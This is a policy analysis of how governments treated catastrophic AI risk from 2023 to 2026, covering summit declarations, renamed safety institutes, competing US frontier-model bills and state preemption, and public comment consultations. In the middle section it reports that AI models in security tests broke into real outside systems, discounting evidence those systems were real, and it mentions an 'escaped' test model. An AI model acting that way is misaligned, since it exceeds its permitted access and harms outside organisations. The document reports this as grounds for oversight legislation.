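The plan Trump had ordered, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out on 23 July 2025. Its three parts cover faster innovation, infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and international diplomacy and security. Agencies were to remove rules that hold AI back and consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds. The administration also wanted references to misinformation removed from NIST's guide to AI risk. The plan did not address copyright, though Trump spoke about it at the launch.

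Yet the plan's section on security could be read as a continuation of Biden's policy. CAISI was to test how useful frontier models are for cyberattacks and for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The plan also backed research into how AI systems reach their outputs and how people can control them.

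### What each summit named as a risk

Four joint texts show how the vocabulary changed.

| Summit | Severe risks named | Other harms named | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; "catastrophic" harm | Bias, loss of privacy, deceptive content, disinformation | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
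| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Threats to privacy, environmental footprint, unequal access | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | None in particular | Inequality, concentrated markets, unreliable information, effects on jobs, energy use | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, but not the US or Britain |
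| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Potential security aspects" | Demand for energy and natural resources | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US, Britain and China |

Governments addressed severe risk in most detail in Seoul, six months after Bletchley. Ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, or if it could copy itself and adapt without human permission. They planned to define thresholds at which a model's risks become severe and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

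But the agenda had also begun to broaden by then. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) lists safety, innovation and inclusivity as three linked goals. Ministers promised to respect copyright and other intellectual property. The declaration doesn't include the word "bias", which was in the Bletchley text. The leaders looked forward to the "AI Action Summit" in France, so the organisers had already removed "safety" from the title nine months before Vance drew attention to the change.

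The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, Business Standard reported, but their complaints differed. Vance argued against regulation in his speech, while a British spokesman said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain, in other words, thought the text gave some severe risks too little attention.

India's text went further in the same direction and won more support. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) mostly covers wider access to AI, worker training and economic growth, and almost every scheme in it is voluntary. It drops bias, privacy and disinformation as well as weapons and loss of control. The embassy lists 89 endorsements, and Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal, later listed 91.

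These declarations are a poor guide to what any single government was doing. A declaration has to suit everyone who signs it, so it tends to include less as the number of signatories grows, and the host chooses the theme. The drop in attention to catastrophic risk between Bletchley and New Delhi partly reflects India's interest in access to AI and the difficulty of satisfying almost 90 delegations. Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration while spending tens of millions of pounds a year on testing frontier models.

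### What governments dropped and what they renamed

The clearest evidence on the British institute is the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the institute's new name. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". The same announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, maintained the focus had been on security from the start, though at the institute's launch fifteen months earlier the government had advertised tools for detecting bias.

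Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks stayed on the institute's list, which now also included fraud. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the interior ministry on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Fraud and criminal misuse are present harms, so Britain did not simply shift its attention from present to future dangers or the reverse. It kept the dangers that police and security services see as their responsibility and dropped one outside it.

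Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the parliamentary committee that oversees the department. He wrote that other programmes in the department would deal with bias, including a competition that funds ways to make AI fairer. He also kept loss of control on the list without using the term, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from the people who misuse them. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the opposing view, from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. A small competition seems a modest replacement for a place in the remit of a well-funded national institute.

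The institute's staffing and funding followed much the same pattern as its remit. The AI Safety Institute (2024) had two dozen researchers in February 2024. Now renamed the AI Security Institute, it reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. "Researchers" and "technical staff" may not match exactly, but the institute clearly grew after the word "safety" went out of favour. Spending plans from DSIT, its parent department, show £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million in each of the next four years, a cut of 9 per cent that inflation will deepen. The plans still commit funding to the end of the decade, which fits Downs's expectation that agencies founded at a peak of concern will outlast that concern.

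The American change was more substantial. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 2025), CAISI's tasks include testing AI systems for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI is also to look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems and defend American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. The focus on "demonstrable" risks favours dangers that tests can already show. Lutnick's list omits loss of control, which Biden had written into the definition of a dangerous model, although the July plan brought it back as a research topic.

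Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called it a continuation of the core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie has the better case on biological and cyber threats, since the testing continued. Carvao's reading fits better on accountability, because Biden's order required the largest developers to report to the government, while CAISI's agreements with them are voluntary.

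### Which explanations fit the dates

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who advises the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, offers three possible reasons for the shift: changes of government, other problems that came to seem more urgent, and a stronger sense of competition over AI. Whittlestone does not choose between them, but the order of events helps to do so.

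The presidential election explains the American reversal well. Senator Ted Cruz attacked Biden's order while it was still a draft, calling it "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day in office. Public opinion seems to have mattered less than the change of government. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute soon after Biden signed the order, 69 per cent supported it, including 64 per cent of Republicans, though the institute campaigns for AI regulation, so the figure may be on the high side.

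Elections explain Europe less well. The word "safety" had been dropped from the title of France's summit by May 2024, before the American and British elections that year. Britain's Labour party won power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, so if its victory had any effect, it should have moved catastrophic risk up the agenda.

Britain's turn towards growth was under way before Vance's speech. Kyle's government had published a plan for economic growth through AI in January, before Trump took office. Vance may have affected the timing and wording of the British change, since Kyle announced it three days after the speech and Fortune (2025) noticed how similar the two men sounded.

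Competition with China was a theme throughout 2025. CyberScoop (2025) reported from Paris that the Trump administration had put innovation and competing with China first. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the argument fails on its own terms. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country would give up lasting protection for a lead that soon disappears.

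The timing counts against rivalry with China as an explanation for the fall in 2025. Abiri dates the Regulation Sacrifice from 2022, so the idea was already current when catastrophic risk rose on government agendas. Biden also referred in his order to the need for America to lead, and Sunak invited China to Bletchley. The rivalry better explains which risks stayed on the agenda. A government worried about China has good reason to keep testing whether AI can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and little reason to keep a programme on biased hiring software.

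The release of DeepSeek's R1 model explains little of the fall in 2025, although it is often cited as a cause. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and R1 came close to the best American models at what seemed a far lower cost. R1 appeared on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, but Republicans had promised that repeal six months earlier, so the release cannot have caused it. American technology shares did not fall sharply until 27 January, four days after Executive Order 14179. The release could still have sharpened Vance's speech and the July plan.

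Industry pressure began before 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a technology trade group, criticised Biden's order when it was new, but it stayed in force for the rest of his presidency, so lobbying was not enough without a president who agreed with it. Abiri quotes OpenAI and Google on the race with China, from submissions they made in March 2025. The order had been revoked and the Paris summit had ended by then, though the companies could still influence the July plan. The industry was also divided, since the heads of three leading laboratories had helped to start the alarm in 2023 by signing the extinction statement.

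Governments may have lost interest because the predicted disasters did not arrive. This explanation is the hardest to test, because there is no dated event to compare with the decline in interest. The laboratories never paused, models much stronger than GPT-4 came out, and nothing resembling the warnings happened, so politicians could reasonably have felt that the warnings were false alarms. But interest had risen in 2023 without a disaster, and fifteen months without one is poor evidence about the risk itself, since the Statement on AI Risk gave no date and concerned systems that nobody had yet built.

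Kyle's letter also suggests that officials had not relaxed. Ten days after taking "safety" out of the institute's name, Kyle wrote that the AI capabilities that matter most to national security had shown a clear upward trend over the previous eighteen months, and that the country "cannot afford to ignore" risks from the models themselves.

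## Why did catastrophic risk return to US law-making in 2026, and what was offered in exchange?

In the United States, members of both parties took up the risks from frontier models again in 2026. By early December they had drafted or outlined at least five federal plans for regulating the companies that build these models, but none had become law. Under the best-known plans, developers would accept federal safety duties, and in exchange the states would give up some of their power over those companies.

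### From Mythos to the White House Accord

In April Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. They received it to help them secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

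At the start of June, President Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

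Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had believed they were in a simulation because their instructions described one, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

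On 29 September Trump and a group of companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have auditors a month before the standards exist.

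### Which events officials cited

Officials cited the break-ins most plainly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. They wrote that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the damage such systems could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii argued in an interview for rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

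But the first bills came before the incidents. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs in 2025, and Obernolte and Trahan published their draft seven weeks before the July breakout. When they introduced FRONTIER, co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited the breakout, noting that an advanced system had escaped its developer's test environment "just this week" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). The incidents gave sponsors a better argument for bills they had already written, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

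Warnings from inside the companies probably mattered too. Solender dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly in September about existential risks from their own products. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cited "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings in November. There is less evidence that the July letter had a separate effect. None of FRONTIER's six sponsors mentioned Mythos when they announced the bill. Trump's June order may have been partly a response to Mythos, since the order dealt with cybersecurity, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

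The country's most powerful Republicans resisted legislation even after the incidents. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned Congress not to "smother American innovation" and sent the House into a six-week recess without acting on AI. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", but he signed the Accord fifteen days later. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted to answer public alarm without a law. The Accord's commitments are voluntary, which is consistent with either explanation.

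### How state laws became something to trade

Congress could make a trade because states had legislated first. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to prevent their models from causing mass casualties or $500 million or more in damage, and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law based on a model's size could miss dangerous smaller ones. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must report serious incidents to the state.

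New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. All three states' laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Republicans in Congress had first tried to stop state AI laws without offering much in return. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, as part of a large budget bill. Groups with little else in common opposed it. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state rules on chatbots and social media, musicians and actors wanted to keep laws against imitations of their voices, and AI safety groups wanted to protect bills such as SB 53 and RAISE. State attorneys general and many Republican governors also objected.

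Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter moratorium with exemptions for children and creators, then abandoned it. Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry and a law protecting performers' voices. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote suggests that preemption fails when it threatens several groups at once and gives none of them a federal law to replace the state laws they would lose.

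Trump's next attempt was Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, which set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An order cannot itself repeal a state law, so Trump also told his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. The proposal was to leave alone state rules on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI, but the order contained no such exemption for creators.

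The result was *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a list of non-binding recommendations to Congress that the White House published on 20 March 2026. The administration wanted light regulation and a federal law that would override burdensome state rules. It also asked for measures to protect children, shield households from the electricity costs of data centres and prevent government censorship through AI. It preferred to leave the copyright dispute to the courts. In June the White House was still sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

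### Federal duties in return for state powers

Unlike the moratorium, the June draft offered the states' supporters federal safety requirements. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. They would also have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, for three years, no state could enforce a law aimed specifically at the development of AI models.

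Trahan and Obernolte argued for a single national standard and wrote that AI policy could only be "built to last if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Trahan's office added that the federal government could administer such rules better and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

But much of what the draft offered already existed. California's SB 53 uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines. It also defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. People in other states can already read the frameworks that companies publish for California. The main gain for the public would have been independent audits by organisations licensed by CAISI, the federal AI testing centre. CAISI would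 also have received $100 million a year for three years. In exchange, the states would have lost the right to set stricter rules than the federal ones.

That loss depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while the June draft gives them 15 days. New York could keep its shorter deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but a ceiling would replace it. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling" and called preemption a "generational mistake".

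The states' rules could also disappear before the federal ones work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that Congress can displace state laws quickly, while methods for testing models and a supply of qualified assessors take years to build.

Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act preempts less state law than the June draft, which covered any law specifically about model development. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that such laws are hard to distinguish from laws about use. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to refuse to discuss methods of suicide regulates how people use the product, but the developer may have to retrain the model to comply. FRONTIER bars states from imposing catastrophic-risk duties on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident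 reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. The summary does not mention a three-year expiry.

The federal duties grew at the same time. Every developer of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, would have to publish a report on the model and disclose critical incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a framework and an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to give a licensed verifier continuing access to their records.

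The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model could pass despite a large risk if its benefits were large enough. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. Someone who thinks no company should take a 1 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would want a fixed limit on the risk instead.

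### Who could stop a dangerous model

The plans differ most on who would have to act first. Under FRONTIER, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost the company $10 million a day for each violation, or $900 million over 90 days for a single violation, and could be a crime if wilful.

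In September senators discussed a broader power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks among Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof of reasonable precautions. A duty of care can cover dangers that nobody listed in advance, but a developer may not know what counts as reasonable until a regulator or judge decides.

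Anthropic's own draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court that a model was dangerous before the model could be blocked. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with FRONTIER. The judge would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to weigh how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft does not also tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

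| Plan | Outside checks | Power to stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Auditors with a CAISI licence | No emergency power; attorneys general may seek injunctions over violations | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Annual audits, plus licensed verifiers at the largest developers | Commerce secretary acts first and must justify the order at a hearing | Overrides state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
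| Senate draft (September) | Still in dispute | Government blocks a release; the company may sue | Overrides state laws, to an extent not yet public |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce Department must first persuade a court | Overrides frontier laws and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | Independent review | Emergency authority for serious and immediate danger | Sets a floor that states may exceed |

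The SAFE AI Act, from Jacobs, Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, departs from this exchange by placing federal duties on developers while letting states set stronger ones. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other safety, consumer and family groups had already asked Senate leaders, on 16 September, for binding federal standards that states could add to. The sponsors now need votes from members whose main reason to support a federal law was preemption.

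### What the bills offered on present harms and creative work

As the bills became stricter about catastrophe, they covered fewer other subjects. The June draft had titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. It would have raised the maximum fine for several kinds of fraud from $1 million to $2 million, increased penalties when fraudsters use AI, and punished the use of AI to impersonate federal officials. Employers who made mass layoffs would have had to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses. The labour department would have forecast employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI and studied a programme to help displaced workers.

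FRONTIER contains none of this. But Trahan and Obernolte presented the bill as one part of their larger framework and left states free to act on most present harms, so its narrow scope does not mean they had dropped those concerns. Congress was also considering separate bills. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), the Senate passed a bill in January that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, while a ban on deceptive AI in federal elections had only been introduced.

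| Plan | Present harms | Creators' claims |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Covers fraud, impersonation of officials and job losses; leaves states free to regulate AI's use | No consent or payment; overrides California's law on training data |
| FRONTIER Act | No separate federal duties; preserves state laws on minors, AI's use and general harms | No consent or payment; probably leaves the California law alone |
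| Senate draft | Reported terms concern catastrophic risk | No reported terms |
| Anthropic's draft | Exempts child-safety and other state laws from preemption | No reported terms |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal duties concern frontier safety; states may adopt stronger protections | No specific promise |

Creators would have lost the benefit of a state disclosure law under the June draft. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which can help an author find out whether a company may have used her books. Trahan's office confirmed in a question-and-answer document that the draft would override this law, Roll Call reported. In its place, a federal agency would have piloted a template for documenting models, with entries such as the training data's cutoff date, which reveals almost nothing about whose work a company copied.

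FRONTIER's narrower clause probably leaves AB 2013 in force, because a summary of training data is not a disclosure about catastrophic risk. This helps creators, but they would still have no federal right to consent or payment. Creators' allies needed their support to defeat the moratorium in 2025. A bill that exempts child safety and drops the wider threat to state law can win over some of those allies without settling copyright.

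In the Senate talks, catastrophic risk also competed for time with child safety, a present harm. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child-safety legislation, according to Stan, and this delayed work on catastrophic risk.

### Too weak, too strong, or written for the companies

Many critics thought the bills were too weak to justify any preemption. House Democrats' commission on AI complained that the June draft did not meet the "enormity" of the problem (quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Unions and industry groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan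 AI regulation bill* (2026).

FRONTIER addressed some of these complaints. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption, in comments collected by Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press statements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* agreed that it was better but criticised its remaining preemption and its lack of a route for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had at least promised employees double back pay if a company punished them for reporting.

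*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts an unprepared and underpowered regulator. It also points out that the regulator could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but never lower it. This could become a serious gap if better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, because a model that needed only 10²⁵ operations would fall outside the law.

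Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, conceded that FRONTIER was "not perfect" but wanted a bill that the current Congress could pass and the president would sign. That is a reasonable argument for accepting weak duties but a poor one for preemption with no expiry date, because a later Congress might not strengthen the law.

Trump and Johnson made the opposite complaint, that regulation would hold back the industry. Trump warned that strong rules could drive AI companies into bankruptcy and pointed to China's refusal to slow down. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of FRONTIER, had already argued in July that the bill targets only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone. The spending thresholds support his argument when it comes to audits, but even a small company would have to report if it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

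In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory outside tests and a government power to block risky training, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge of regulatory capture is that large companies want rules that suit them and burden their rivals. If that means burdening small rivals, the charge fits FRONTIER badly, because the most costly duties apply only to the largest developers.

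The capture explanation fits better if capture means that companies protect themselves from stricter rules. Anthropic's October draft would have removed state frontier laws, let evaluators certify themselves and given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. FRONTIER reduces that danger by requiring verifiers to have a licence, but developers would still choose and pay them.

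Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to criticism that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" by promising to revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some other objections.

### Where each measure stood in December

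The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft. FRONTIER was before the House as H.R. 9925, and PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, records no vote on it. The Senate negotiators had not published a text when their talks became public in September. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that another group of senators wanted the Federal Trade Commission to enforce disclosure duties on some AI companies. Anthropic's draft was a lobbying document awaiting revision. Targeted News Service recorded that Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, also as a discussion draft.

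All of the bills had little time left, because a bill that has not passed when a Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Members were already planning for the next Congress while AI bills waited in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

SB 53 had been in force in California since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The White House framework was still a set of recommendations, and the Accord's first deadline was less than four weeks away. The state laws were therefore the only binding American laws written specifically for catastrophic risk from frontier models, and most of the federal plans would have overridden them.

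## Whose concerns reach the agenda?

Early in 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan. Most people who replied wrote about copyright, which the plan does not address. But a written comment is one of the weaker ways to influence a government. Companies, foundations and campaign groups also send witnesses to hearings, hire lobbyists, pay for staff and spend money on elections.

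### What 10,068 commenters said

The White House took comments on its AI Action Plan from 6 February to 15 March 2025. According to NITRD, the federal research office that published the replies, the White House asked which actions would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and spare companies burdensome requirements. That wording invited proposals for growth more than complaints about harm. The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) presents the "huge volume" of replies as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI.

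For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, used AI to sort 10,068 submissions. Individuals sent 9,313 of them, and about 95 per cent of those concerned AI and copyright, often the effects on artists. That is roughly 8,850 comments, or 88 per cent of the total.

IFP judged more than 90 per cent of the individual comments to be extremely short, negative and without substance. It expected to find policy ideas mainly in 721 submissions from organisations, and ended up with 4,784 recommendations. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure and 605 concerned evidence about AI's risks. This is a sensible way to find detailed proposals, but it loses most of what individuals wanted. An illustrator who writes only that companies should not train on her work has still stated a policy preference.

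People who write to a government are not a representative sample of the public. Creators had a specific grievance that gave them a strong motive to comment. The 88 per cent is good evidence of how strongly they felt, but it doesn't reliably show how Americans in general rank AI's problems.

Creators' main demands were much less visible in the wider debate. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) compared artists' concerns with public discussion of AI art and found that the discussion underrepresented ownership and transparency by a factor of seven. Topics that made up 62 per cent of the discussion contained no artist's perspective. Officials who relied on it would have underestimated how much artists cared about ownership. The comments gave the White House a more direct source of information about these concerns.

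### Which requests reached the plan

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, compared the comments with the finished plan. They used topic modelling, in which software identifies topics by finding words that tend to occur together, and compared how often each topic came up among individuals, universities, companies and other groups. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's impact on life, while the others wrote more about how to develop it. The plan mainly matched the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

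IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, separately compared the plan with 755 comments from organisations. The table combines IAPP's findings with what IFP found each group emphasised.

| Commenters | What they emphasised | Treatment in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Copyright and its effects on artists | Absent |
| Advocacy organisations | Ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property | No new privacy protections or limits on high-risk uses |
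| Professional societies | Standards, regulation and healthcare | More standards work for NIST, little regulation |
| Think tanks | Security and export controls | Prominent |
| Industry associations | Infrastructure and deregulation | Prominent |
| Frontier AI developers | Global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation | Prominent |

Frontier developers tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks in their submissions.

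The plan resembles the companies' requests, but that does not prove the companies shaped it. Few organisations had asked the government to act against "woke AI", yet the administration made this a top priority, so it was following commitments of its own. It might well have backed data centres even if nobody had submitted a comment. The omissions may also have other explanations. For example, a national privacy law would need Congress, and the plan directs federal agencies but proposes no legislation.

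The plan does not mention copyright, but Trump addressed it in his speech at the launch, arguing that enforcement should not go so far that it inhibits innovation. He seems to have considered creators' concerns without being persuaded by them.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, paid more attention to organised commenters. They read 45 submissions closely and had a language model sort all 10,068 by type of sender and assign each one or two of six outlooks. They discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from "civil society".

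The companies agreed that America should lead in AI and that regulation should be light, and many wanted federal law to override state law. But OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while IBM and Microsoft stressed trust and voluntary standards. Companies rarely mentioned algorithmic discrimination, whereas civil rights groups wanted compulsory audits and a way for people to challenge decisions. Few companies argued for strong measures against long-term or catastrophic risk, with Anthropic the main exception.

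The number of comments was therefore a poor guide to what the administration would adopt. The plan omitted copyright despite its thousands of advocates. It did include testing frontier models for their usefulness in weapons and cyberattacks, probably because this suited the administration's national security aims, though such testing had far fewer advocates.

The sorting has weaknesses. "Civil society" included JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and business associations as well as private individuals, which blurs any contrast with industry. In a trial, two language models agreed on the type of sender for about 99 per cent of comments, but on the outlook for only about 85 per cent. The filter also probably understated outright opposition, since the discarded comments included a crude but clear one calling AI a "huckster scam" with no place in America's future.

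### Smaller consultations in three countries

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations by three governments. The American one was separate from the Action Plan and was about whether developers should publish the weights (trained parameters) of powerful models.

| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Open model weights | National AI roadmap |
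| Time to comment | About nine weeks | About five weeks | Nine days |
| Submissions | 510 (447 published) | 326 | 73 |
| Share from individuals | 36% of those published | 74% | 1% |
| Share from universities and research bodies | 15% of those published | 8% | 58% |

Each of the three consultations drew replies from fewer than one resident in 50,000. The governments advertised them mainly through official channels, so most replies probably came from people who already followed the subject.

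Aaronson and Moreno conclude that no government really changed its policy in response to the comments it received. Their best case is Colombia, where the ministry published its final roadmap six days after comments closed and kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told them its staff had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but the final text does not show which changes resulted.

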